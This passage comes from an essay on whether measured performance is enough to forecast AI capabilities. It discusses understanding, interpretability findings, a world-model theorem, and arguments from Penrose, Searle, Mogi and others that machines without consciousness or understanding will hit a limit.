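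Block's full machine would never fail in this way, because its table has no gaps, but nobody could build it. If a speaker has only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10^100 possible conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. So a system that does well on far more cases than it could store must be working out at least some of its answers. This favours the performance-only view, because we can rule out a pure table by testing widely enough, without any theory of understanding.

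Wide testing is less good at ruling out shortcuts. A third program, for example, adds each column of digits separately and never carries. It scores 100% on a benchmark where no sum needs carrying, even if the benchmark has thousands of questions, but it gets about 70% of all three-digit sums wrong. A single question that needs carrying would expose the flaw, but only somebody who knows that carrying matters would think to ask it. In a test of understanding, the examiner uses this sort of knowledge to work out which facts the right answer depends on, and then changes those facts.

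Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that sceptics in effect regard language models as real-world approximations of Block's machine, more flexible than a lookup table but still dependent on superficial statistics about which words follow which. If the sceptics were right, scores should drop sharply on questions unlike the training text.

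### The doctor's question

A defender of the performance-only view might accept all this and still see no need for the word "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reply to that position in a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a perplexing patient and has to decide how far to trust its intriguing diagnosis. Suppose she considers the model a statistical program and would rather not ask whether it understands the disease.

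A mathematical description of the model doesn't distinguish an excellent diagnosis from a ludicrous one. In both cases, the model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them in layers and produces probabilities for the next piece of text. If she says instead that the model matches patterns, she still needs to separate pattern-matching that follows the causes of disease from pattern-matching that follows the wording of case notes, which is the distinction between understanding and parroting in other words.

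So she checks the model's record. It scored 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnoses, but a model can reach that score partly through shortcuts, and two models with the same score may give this patient different diagnoses. She could look only at how the model did on similar patients. But which patients count as similar depends on which disease this patient has, and she was using the model to find that out.

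The doctor needs to know what stays the same in the model from one case to the next. She needs to know whether its diagnosis would change if one of the causes of the disease were absent, and whether the diagnosis would survive a rewording of the notes and the model would succeed on new kinds of cases. She also needs to know whether the diagnosis fits the model's output about the course of the disease and its treatment, and whether the model has found a rule behind the cases it learned from. Queloz and Beckmann match each question to a philosophical account of understanding, such as Woodward's for the one about causes, and those of Hills and de Regt for the one about rewording and new cases. They call this the reintroduction argument, because the doctor set out to avoid the concept of understanding and has brought it back under other names.

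The part about similar patients is convincing. The same difficulty arose in METR's forecasts when someone had to decide which measured tasks a new task most resembles. Answering that question well relies on a view about what success depends on.

The conclusion that she can't avoid the concept of understanding is less secure. The doctor already has a forecast without it, 95% or somewhat less because the patient is unusual. She lacks only a way to improve that figure for this patient, and some ways of doing so don't seem to involve asking about understanding. She could run the model ten times and count how often it gives the same diagnosis, or consult a second model with different training. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that agreement across runs is a form of robustness and so belongs on their list. But then the list covers almost any evidence that could help her, and the argument is partly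 about what to call that evidence. When the case is new and the record is thin, a forecaster can still follow the practical advice and ask how a system's answers depend on the causes at work, without calling this understanding.

Barman and colleagues would have the doctor ask the model more questions. Queloz and Beckmann would prefer to look inside it as well. They define a model as understanding what it is doing in a given case when internal parts that reflect the relevant structure of the subject control its answer. One reason they give is that abilities which go together in people are more likely to occur separately in language models, so a model's good explanation is weaker evidence of good practice than a person's would be.

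### Concepts, facts and principles

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Beckmann and Queloz sort the field's findings into three levels of understanding.

The first level is concepts. A network represents its input as long lists of numbers, or points in a space, and certain directions in that space correspond to particular things. In the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that became active for photographs of the bridge and for descriptions of it in many languages. When they strengthened this direction and someone asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge, which shows that the direction affects the model's output.

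Connections between concepts give a model facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and can also support a diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues, whose work Queloz and Beckmann describe, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The researchers traced this answer through an internal representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question did not mention, rather than to a simple association between words in the question and words in the answer. When they suppressed that representation, the model's first suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, which it had also represented as an alternative diagnosis. This is roughly what the doctor hoped to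 find out, though it covers only one kind of diagnosis in one kind of case.

At the level of principles, a model replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that generates them. The standard example is "grokking", which a researcher discovered in a small network learning modular addition. Modular addition starts over at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 = 2. The network soon got all its training sums right but failed on the rest. With further training, it became accurate on sums it had not trained on, and its internal workings became simpler.

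Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out the procedure. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a circle with 12 positions, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. They add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2. The network can't read a single final angle very precisely, so it repeats the addition on several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, and picks the answer that fits all of them.

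Grokking provides a real example like the two adding programs. The network has the same perfect score on the training sums before and after its scores on fresh sums jump. Testing it on fresh sums is enough to distinguish the two stages, so the performance-only view can account for the difference. But someone watching only those scores would have seen them stay flat for a long time and might well have predicted that they would never rise. Nanda and colleagues found that the general procedure had been forming gradually inside the network well before the jump, so knowing about the mechanism would have improved a forecast based on the scores alone. This was a small network with a single task, though, and we shouldn't assume that the abilities of large models usually arrive with such a clear warning.

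Large models do contain procedures of this kind. Feucht and colleagues (2026), whom Queloz and Beckmann also discuss, studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. They found that it uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours, although they had expected it to handle months on a circle of 12 and weekdays on a circle of 7. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 in decimal arithmetic, then converts 14 into February. A forecaster who had found these neurons while studying sums and months would have had reason to expect correct answers about weekdays before testing any, provided that the model uses the same neurons for weekdays and no other part overrides them.

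Because of that proviso, Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the underlying procedure is, from its hold on the model's behaviour, which is how reliably the model uses that procedure. A model that always uses a shallow procedure can produce the same patchy results as one that uses a deep procedure only occasionally.

Two systems that fail the same questions may deserve different forecasts, depending on whether they lack the procedure or have it but don't use it reliably. A model that lacks the procedure probably needs more basic training, while one that has it may need only a little further training or more time to reason, so its scores could rise quickly. Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found something like the second case in a model that had not yet been trained in reasoning. The model could already plan, check and backtrack,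 and a simple program that chose which of these to do next closed most of the gap between it and a fully trained reasoning model.

### A theorem about world models

These examples show that some models have learned general procedures, but not that a capable system has to learn them. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that it might not have to, because a machine that keeps sensing and reacting can use the world as its own model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that agents that can pursue a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must contain a model of their environment, so they cannot work the way Brooks suggested.

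A world model here means information inside a system that is sufficient to predict how its environment responds to actions. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also apply the term to video generators and simulators. The theorem's environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. For each state and action, fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. The agent sees the current state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random.

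The goals are instructions such as "reach state A, then take action B, then reach state C", possibly joined by "or". The number n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in sequence. The theorem compares the agent with the best possible one, using a failure rate δ such that, for every goal of up to n sub-goals,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

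With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as any agent could. Now let P be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some next state. Theorem 1 states that an observer who sees only how the agent chooses can calculate an estimate P̂ of that probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This holds whatever the agent is made of and however it was trained. The bound shrinks as the goals get longer and as the agent gets better:

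| True probability P | Sub-goals n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.0067 |

The first row is uninformative, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. With 51 sub-goals, the agent must have learned the probability to within about a tenth. More surprisingly, the agent in the third row must also have an accurate model, even though it may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. Its goals are so long that an agent without an accurate model would do even worse. In the last row, the possible error is almost seven times the probability itself, so a competent agent may have learned almost nothing about rare events.

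The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and that an observer wants to find this number by watching the agent. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet either by pressing a red button and then seeing the door open at most 6 times in 10 pulls, or by pressing a blue button and then seeing it open more than 6 times. The chance of more than 6 is 0.65, so a good agent presses blue. The observer then replaces 6 with 7. The chance of more than 7 is only 0.38, so the agent presses red. The observer can infer from this switch that the lever works about seven times in ten. Longer goals, such as ones with a hundred pulls, give a more precise estimate.

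A second theorem shows that the length of the goals is essential. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no such model, and nobody can learn anything about how large the probabilities are from their choices, even if those choices are perfect. For example, an agent that picks the better of two buttons shows which one is more likely to work, but it would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

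Few real agents are good at every goal in such a large set. To test agents that fall short of this, Richens and colleagues built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities, most of them zero. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, some much longer than others. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The estimates were still good on average, and the average error was lower for agents that could handle longer goals, falling at about the rate the theorem predicts for the worst case. This suggests that the result doesn't require an agent to be good at every goal, though the environment is tiny.

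Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two other assumptions. The result now covers agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet no model can be recovered from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that randomise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals made up of 101 sub-goals, the error can be about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never randomises. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough to recover the model.

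The extended theorem also covers agents that can't see the whole state of their environment, but this part is less impressive than it sounds. The theorem doesn't penalise delay, so an optimal agent can make its first choice and then act at random until the right situation comes up, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that penalising delay might make the result false. If the goals describe what the agent observes rather than the environment's actual state, an agent can be optimal without any knowledge of the world.

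In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related result. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which is a model of what causes what. This takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. For example, an agent that knows how often a low barometer reading and a storm occur together can plan while everything works as usual. If somebody glues the needle in place, the agent also needs to know that the weather moves the barometer and not the reverse. This counterfactual competence matters most to forecasters when a system will work in conditions nobody has tested.

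### What the theorem gives a forecaster

According to the theorem, an agent that reliably achieves long and varied goals has a world model. The converse does not hold, because an agent with an excellent world model may still plan badly and achieve very little. Finding a world model inside a system is therefore encouraging, but it is not enough to predict success.

The reverse inference, that a gap in what a system knows can limit what it will reliably do, is safer. Suppose a forecaster knows that a lever works half the time, but recovers a figure of 0.7 from the agent's choices among goals of 15 sub-goals. The agent's error is 0.2, and the bound on that error for n = 15 and δ = 0.1 is just under 0.2, so the agent's failure rate across goals of that length must be above 0.1. The forecaster learns this from the agent's first move in each task, without waiting for it to finish any. Nobody has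 yet turned this into a practical test for large models, whose environments have no short list of states.

Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the information is present in the agent's policy, the rule that chooses an action given a situation and a goal. They have not proved that the agent uses the information to plan. The counterpart of Block's machine here is a table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. The theorem applies to this table, and an observer could recover an accurate world model from its entries, although the table only looks up actions. Such a table would be too large to build, since the number of goals grows with n even faster than the number of conversations grows with their length. Still, having a world model in the theorem's sense doesn't guarantee that a system has explanatory competence or could put what it knows into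 words.

Someone who thinks measured performance is enough can fairly cite the theorem as support, because the observer recovers the world model from behaviour alone. Anyone who knew how the agent would choose for every goal could calculate the model, so knowing the model would add nothing to their predictions. In the same way, knowing whether Russell's program was conscious would add nothing to predictions based on a complete analysis of it.

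Forecasters never see everything a system does, and they want to predict how it will do on tasks that nobody has run. Evidence that the system has learned how its environment works can change their forecast, because the system can use that knowledge for many goals. Richens and colleagues observe that an agent that masters certain sets of simple tasks must know enough, in principle, to achieve any well-defined goal in the same environment. If forecasters could identify such a set for programming or medicine, it would give them a better basis for predictions than a larger number of similar test questions would.

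The theorem also suggests where progress will be slow. If long-range competence requires an accurate model, an agent can be reliable over long horizons only where it can learn one. In a field where the data are sparse or the system is too complex to model in advance, the agent has to learn as it goes, only as fast as results arrive. An AI system can check a thousand programs in an afternoon, but it has to wait years to see how a forest recovers from a fire. Richens and colleagues apply this limit to natural agents as well as artificial ones, so the limit gives no reason to expect machines to do less than people can.

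## The view that machines without consciousness or real understanding will reach a limit

A shortage of data slows people and machines alike. Some philosophers and scientists expect a further limit that stops only machines, because machines lack consciousness or real understanding. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose described four positions on thinking and computation in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) reviewed in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. In slightly simplified form, they are:

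- **A:** All thinking is computation, and running the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- **B:** The brain's physical action produces awareness. A computer could simulate that action, but the simulation alone would not produce awareness.
- **C:** The brain's physical action produces awareness, and no computer could even simulate that action properly.
- **D:** Science cannot explain awareness in physical, computational or any other terms.

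Of the four positions, only C implies a limit on capabilities. Someone who holds C, as Penrose does, expects computers to be unable to do some things that people can. People often confuse C with B because both deny that computation alone produces awareness. But someone who holds B can expect a computer to do everything a person visibly does, since an accurate simulation of a brain would answer questions just as the brain does.

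Chalmers points out that position D concerns how to explain awareness, not what produces it, and he accepts both A and D. A person can believe that science will never explain why pain hurts and still expect computers to make Nobel-level discoveries.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle used his Chinese room thought experiment to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle imagines himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules to work out which characters to pass back, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. Yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also only manipulates symbols according to rules. Some critics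 replied that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

This argument implies no limit on performance, because it assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. Anyone who cites the Chinese room to predict that a chatbot will fail at law or medicine is using an argument that takes the chatbot's success for granted. (Searle has also argued that machines without consciousness have no motives, but that is a claim about propensity.)

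Someone who doubts that anybody could write such a good rulebook is making a claim about capabilities, which needs its own argument, such as the one Penrose offers.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and it is easiest to follow in terms of computations that never stop. For example, a program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run forever, and anyone can see why. Suppose that one program, A, contained every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Make a numbered list of all programs that take a single number as input, and write C_q(n) for what program q does with the number n. Given q and n, A stops if it establishes that C_q(n) never stops. A is sound if it never gets this wrong. The argument then goes as follows:

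1. Give A the same number twice. The computation A(n, n) depends only on n, so it must appear somewhere on the list. Call its place k, so that A(n, n) = C_k(n).
2. Now let n be k. Then A(k, k) = C_k(k).
3. If A(k, k) stopped, A would have "established" that C_k(k) never stops. But these are the same computation, so A would be wrong.
4. So if A is sound, C_k(k) never stops, and A can never establish this.
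5. Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps, and so knows something that A can't establish.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find mathematical truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, but it still allows that mathematicians use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one whose soundness they can't recognise.

Several critics, including the computer scientist Drew McDermott, took the first way out and pointed to the errors mathematicians make. Penrose (1996) replied that such errors are correctable, and that mathematicians can usually recognise a mistake if they work at it for long enough. He added that if mathematical reasoning were unsound at its root, most of science would collapse with it. Chalmers doesn't rely on errors, because he finds it implausible that people must be unsound to see the truths in question.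 But Penrose defends an ideal of what mathematicians could establish in principle. He grants that it may seem reasonable to think actual mathematicians are computational even if the ideal is not, though he thinks it would then be hard to explain how they get close to the ideal. A forecaster wants to compare machines with actual mathematicians, who make mistakes and run out of time.

The second way out seems better. A program that captured human reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and Chalmers sees no reason to think anyone could tell that it was sound. Penrose had argued in the book that people could break the program down into axioms and rules, and would find each obviously correct. Chalmers answers that a neural network doesn't break down this way, or at best yields rules about as complicated as the whole network.

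In his reply, Penrose asks where such an unfathomable program could have come from. He thinks natural selection is an unlikely source, because our ancestors gained nothing from being able to settle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory. If people built the program, they would know the procedure that produced it even if they couldn't read the result. The point about natural selection has some force, but an ability that evolved for other purposes may extend to mathematics. Penrose himself thinks selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, so he needs to show that no computation could provide one. Knowing the procedure wouldn't help the builders much. AI companies know exactly how they train their language models, but they can't use that knowledge to prove that a model will never assert a falsehood.

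Penrose has a further argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect the program. Suppose a mathematician wonders whether some system F captures all the methods of proof available to people. She trusts those methods, so if she is F, then F is sound. The larger system F′, made of F plus the assumption "I am F", must also be sound. The Gödel sentence of F′, which expresses that F′ is consistent, is therefore true. She has worked this out using only F and the assumption, so F′ should be able to prove it too. But by Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove this sentence if F′ is consistent, so she concludes that she is not F.

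Chalmers considers this the better argument and thinks the mistake is her certainty that she is sound. To show this, he constructs a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". Someone who is certain of her own consistency can reason that believing G would make her inconsistent, and that she therefore doesn't believe it. But that conclusion amounts to G, so she now believes G and has contradicted herself. The contradiction doesn't depend on her being a computer, so it can't show that she isn't one.

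Penrose answers that the trouble disappears if she is certain only about statements of the form "this computation never stops". He imagines a system that asserts all the true statements of this form and no false ones, and shows that it can trust itself without contradiction, because G is not a statement of this form. He is right about that system, but no computer could be one. If the reasoner is a computer, "I do not believe G" means that a search for G through everything the computer will ever assert never stops. That is a statement of the same form, so the contradiction returns. A consistent computer therefore can't be certain of its own consistency in the way the argument requires. Penrose thinks human mathematicians have this certainty. A defender of AI can say they have only well-founded confidence, and the theorem doesn't settle who is right.

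Even if Penrose were right, his argument would be of little use to a forecaster. It shows that every sound program misses some truth, but that truth may differ from program to program, and programmers can add it to the next program as an axiom. Chalmers also notes that the argument relies on the outer limits of mathematics, where people have already added such statements many times over, and that the methods of everyday mathematics pose no difficulty. The argument therefore doesn't imply that any particular famous open problem is too hard for computers, and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which De Toffoli and Duede discuss in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, doesn't by itself refute it.

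Penrose made broader claims about performance. When the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person will ever say is finite, so some program could reproduce it, Penrose replied that the program would have to store answers to every possible follow-up question. Block's conversation machine has the same problem. Penrose expected that a computer without genuine understanding would, in most cases, "eventually be found out" under sensitive enough questioning. He also didn't believe that a computer-controlled robot could converse as easily and intelligently as the robot mathematician in a dialogue he had written. Both claims cover every system that only computes, however large, and he gave no date for either. No test result could disprove the first, because a machine that passes may not have faced the right question yet. The second would count as a forecast if Penrose had said who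 would judge the conversation and by when.

### Conscious supremacy

Computational functionalists must reject Penrose's position, since they hold that a computer running the right program would be conscious. But they can still expect machines without such a program to reach a limit. In *Artificial intelligence, human cognition, and conscious supremacy* (2024), the neuroscientist Ken Mogi proposes that conscious processes can carry out some computations that systems without consciousness can't carry out in any practical time. He calls this conscious supremacy, by analogy with quantum supremacy. An ordinary computer can in principle factor any number that a quantum computer can, but it may take impractically long. Likewise, conscious supremacy doesn't require the brain to do anything uncomputable.

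Mogi gives the example of seeing a yellow Volkswagen Beetle. Different circuits in the brain represent colour and shape, and the brain has to combine the two correctly. With 20 colours and 50 shapes there are 1,000 possible combinations, and adding 10 textures makes 10,000. Mogi compares this to factoring large numbers, where the possibilities also multiply quickly. But image-recognition programs already identify yellow cars without checking every combination, so the example doesn't show that consciousness is needed.

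Mogi's other candidates include directing attention flexibly, coping with new contexts and making decisions. He comes closest to a prediction when he writes that fully self-driving cars without conscious human intervention "might turn out to be impossible". He gives no date, and "fully" could describe a taxi on mapped city streets or a car that can drive on any road in any weather. He admits that he has not identified any computation unique to consciousness.

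His method of looking for one also makes the hypothesis hard to test. He starts with everything people can compute and removes whatever AI systems can already do:

X = everything people can compute, minus (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the abilities of existing AI systems, and X is where he looks for computations that need consciousness. Each time a machine learns something new, X gets smaller. This is a sensible way to narrow a search, but a forecaster can't use it to predict that a machine will fail at something, because anything a machine learns to do is then removed from X.

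In *Noise Robustness and Conscious Supremacy*, Mogi (2026) suggests that consciousness may have evolved to let the brain compute reliably despite the noise created by neurons firing irregularly. If so, there is less reason to expect a limit on AI, because digital computers hardly suffer from this kind of noise and may not need consciousness to overcome it. They still have to deal with uncertainty about the world, which Mogi also counts as noise. He now sees no clear reason why AI systems without consciousness couldn't outperform people at the demanding tasks associated with a high IQ.

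VanRullen borrows the name for a scenario about the AI industry. He lists abilities that various theories connect with consciousness, including forming concepts, reasoning deliberately and monitoring one's own thinking. If some of these require the algorithms of consciousness, companies that only scale up their current systems will stall before reaching human-level AI, and training the systems directly on the missing abilities won't be enough. Competition will then lead the companies to build in the necessary algorithms, perhaps without realising it. Mogi would prefer to leave the tasks that need consciousness to people, but VanRullen expects companies to try to automate them.

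VanRullen presents this as a possibility and gives no date. The word "inadvertently" makes the hypothesis hard for a forecaster to use. It gains some support if progress stalls, but if progress continues, either the hypothesis is false or somebody has built a conscious machine by accident, and no accepted test can distinguish the two. A forecaster would have to specify in advance which feature of a system is supposed to matter.

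VanRullen nearly does so. He assumes that consciousness requires grounding, meaning that a system connects its words to what it perceives and does, and he thinks current language models lack it. Together with conscious supremacy, these assumptions imply that systems of the present design will not match people in every domain, however large they get. If one of them did, at least one of the three assumptions would be wrong. But a forecaster could then check for grounding directly, and once the result was known, consciousness might add nothing to the prediction.

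### Subjects that seem to require experience

A different argument starts from the definition of "superintelligence". Bostrom's definition requires a system to outdo the best people in practically every field, and an earlier version includes scientific creativity and general wisdom. Vinding argues in *Consciousness*, an excerpt from his book on intelligence, that anyone who uses this definition can't leave open whether the system is conscious, because some of these fields are about experience.

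General wisdom includes wisdom about ethical questions, such as whether relieving extreme suffering should take priority over everything else. Vinding thinks only someone who knows what suffering is like can consider this question in an informed way. Scientific creativity includes creativity in the science of the mind, which relies on people observing their own experiences and reporting them accurately, and a system without experiences has none to report. Vinding concludes that such a system would have no idea what the best people in these fields were talking about, let alone match them.

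Vinding is clearly right that a system without experiences can't truthfully give first-hand reports of them. But much research on experience uses other people's reports. Biologists have also learned much about how bats find moths by echolocation, though no human knows what that is like. Vinding could answer that biologists at least know what it is like to perceive something. His argument doesn't address the factual question of whether this affects their results.

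Suppose a system without experiences studied thousands of reports and predicted a visual illusion nobody had seen, and people then looked at the image and saw the illusion. Most psychologists would call this a creative contribution to the science of the mind. Vinding writes that an unconscious entity can't show any "genuine" scientific creativity in the direct exploration of consciousness, so he might say that the discovery didn't qualify. In that case, his claim is about how to describe the result and doesn't predict what the system will produce.

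Vinding's claim covers every unconscious system at any time, and he gives no date or task. It is also much narrower than it first appears. A machine could be very bad at describing pain and still surpass everyone at physics, engineering and military strategy. By Vinding's reading of the definition it would not be a superintelligence, but anyone competing against it in those fields would still be at a disadvantage.

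### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith claim in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. In *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), they say that machines will never be intelligent or conscious because nobody can model these capacities mathematically. Their argument therefore doesn't start from a lack of consciousness, and unlike Penrose, they don't think the brain does anything physically special. They even think that a practical intelligence operating below the level of consciousness guides most of what people do, so they and Mogi differ on which part of intelligence is hard.

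Landgrebe and Smith also distinguish their view from Searle's. Searle allows the Chinese room's answers to be perfect, whereas *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) denies that a computer could ever converse as people do. It argues that nobody can construct a mathematical model of human dialogue in its full generality, and that computers therefore cannot master dialogue, because they can only run mathematical models. General intelligence requires that mastery, the paper argues, since even a robot that hauls waste must be able to follow instructions and heed warnings.

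*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) supports the first step with the concept of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average across many parallel histories. They illustrate what happens when this fails with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, because

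½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But if a player wins half her rounds, her money shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while a typical player has about 52 cents.

Machine learning also depends on the assumption that future data will come from the same distribution as past data. Training reduces a system's average error on past data, but that error is a guide to future error only if the assumption holds. Landgrebe and Smith argue that it never holds for human life, because people and their surroundings are complex systems that keep changing, so good results in training and testing don't guarantee good performance in the world.

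But a system can work without a guarantee. A program that watched a few dozen rounds of the gamble could learn the rules and calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is too simple, and say that real complex systems lack such recurrent patterns. Their conclusion then depends on how much pattern there is in human life, which doesn't follow from ergodic theory. They also compare a machine's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures the weather only partially. Yet weather forecasts have improved greatly although the atmosphere is a complex system, and a partial emulation of human abilities could be good enough to do most jobs.

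People also have to learn from the past in a world that keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to such a world without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. They are strict materialists, though, so they accept that a physical system can do this. They point out that simulating a brain exactly would require specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI is possible merely because physics is computable, but it doesn't show that a machine must copy a brain to match its performance.

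Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection in their 2019 paper. They say that we end up speculating once we stop taking human intelligence as our standard, and they note that one popular definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, would make a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons intelligent. That may be a reason to judge machines by human abilities, but it isn't a reason to think that only a model of a human could have those abilities.

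Landgrebe and Smith also doubt the evidence from benchmarks. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory, which suggests that scores were too high. But some of the flawed tests had rejected correct programs, which would have made scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith concede that such problems weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but do not show that it is impossible.

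Their main prediction applies to every computer, present and future. When the first edition came out, the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) summed it up as "not by 2025, not ever". Smith allowed one exception, a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Because the prediction has no end date, it can never be confirmed, but a single machine could refute it if everyone had agreed beforehand on what counts as general intelligence.

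In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith make a more testable claim. They expect that if evaluators keep renewing their tests with material held back from training, machines will turn out to be unable to cope with sequences of text that were not in their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long answer from a language model responds to a sequence nobody has written before. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that models achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to prevent memorisation. To make a capability forecast, they would have to name a test, a score that no system will reach and a date.

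## Does conscious experience do work that could not be done without it?

Conscious supremacy, in both Mogi's version and VanRullen's, requires that experience be useful and that nothing else could do the same work with a practical amount of resources.

### Zombies

A well-known thought experiment seems to show that experience contributes nothing. Chalmers imagines a zombie, a being that acts exactly as a person does, even complaining about toothache, but has no experience. He used zombies to argue that an explanation of everything the brain does would still leave experience unexplained. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) instead uses them to argue that phenomenal consciousness by definition has no functional role, so any link between intelligence and consciousness must be with access consciousness.

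That goes too far, because the definition of phenomenal consciousness leaves open what experience causes. The zombie behaves like a person only because Chalmers stipulates that it does, just as Searle stipulated perfect answers in Chinese. If experience helps to cause behaviour, a being without it would need some substitute to act the same way, and imagining zombies cannot show whether a substitute exists.

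Conceivability is weak evidence about real systems. We can imagine without contradiction a car that runs on an empty tank, but real cars stop. Chalmers thinks the laws of nature probably tie experience to certain kinds of processing, so zombies are conceivable but don't occur. A forecaster needs to know what happens to performance in systems that somebody could build.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

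Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, rely on a mathematical result instead of imagination. Their main target is integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. According to this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole that nobody can reduce to separate pieces. A number called Φ measures this. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output, and Φ is zero. In a recurrent network, signals also loop back, and Φ can be high. The argument goes as follows:

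1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by what people say and do, for example by whether they report seeing an arrow that flashed on a screen.
2. For every recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, to any desired accuracy.
3. No experiment that compares only inputs and outputs can tell these two networks apart.
4. Scientists can't settle the matter by looking at the activity inside, because they are still trying to find out which activity goes with consciousness.
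5. So a theory on which only the recurrent network is conscious is either false or impossible to test.

Step 2 is easiest to see for a network that runs for a fixed time. Wherever the original network sends a signal back around the loop, the replacement sends it forward to a new copy of the units. A loop of 1,000 units that runs for 1,000 steps becomes a feedforward network of a million units that produces the same output.

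Doerig and colleagues also show how to raise Φ without changing behaviour. They insert a component with very high Φ into a feedforward network, then add another that undoes the first one's effect on the signal. This method could produce a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it experiences the smell of ham.

Researchers still dispute whether the argument refutes the theory. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that critics have challenged the argument's premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) defends the view that consciousness is about "being" rather than "doing". Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute, because supporters of the theory accept that the two networks can behave identically. If the theory is true, learning which network is conscious doesn't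 change the forecast for either.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig say in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022) that the theory implies consciousness has no causal power. That seems too strong. Cutting the loops in a working brain would ruin its performance, so the structure that makes the brain conscious, on this theory, contributes a great deal to its performance. The unfolding argument shows only that a different structure could produce the same performance.

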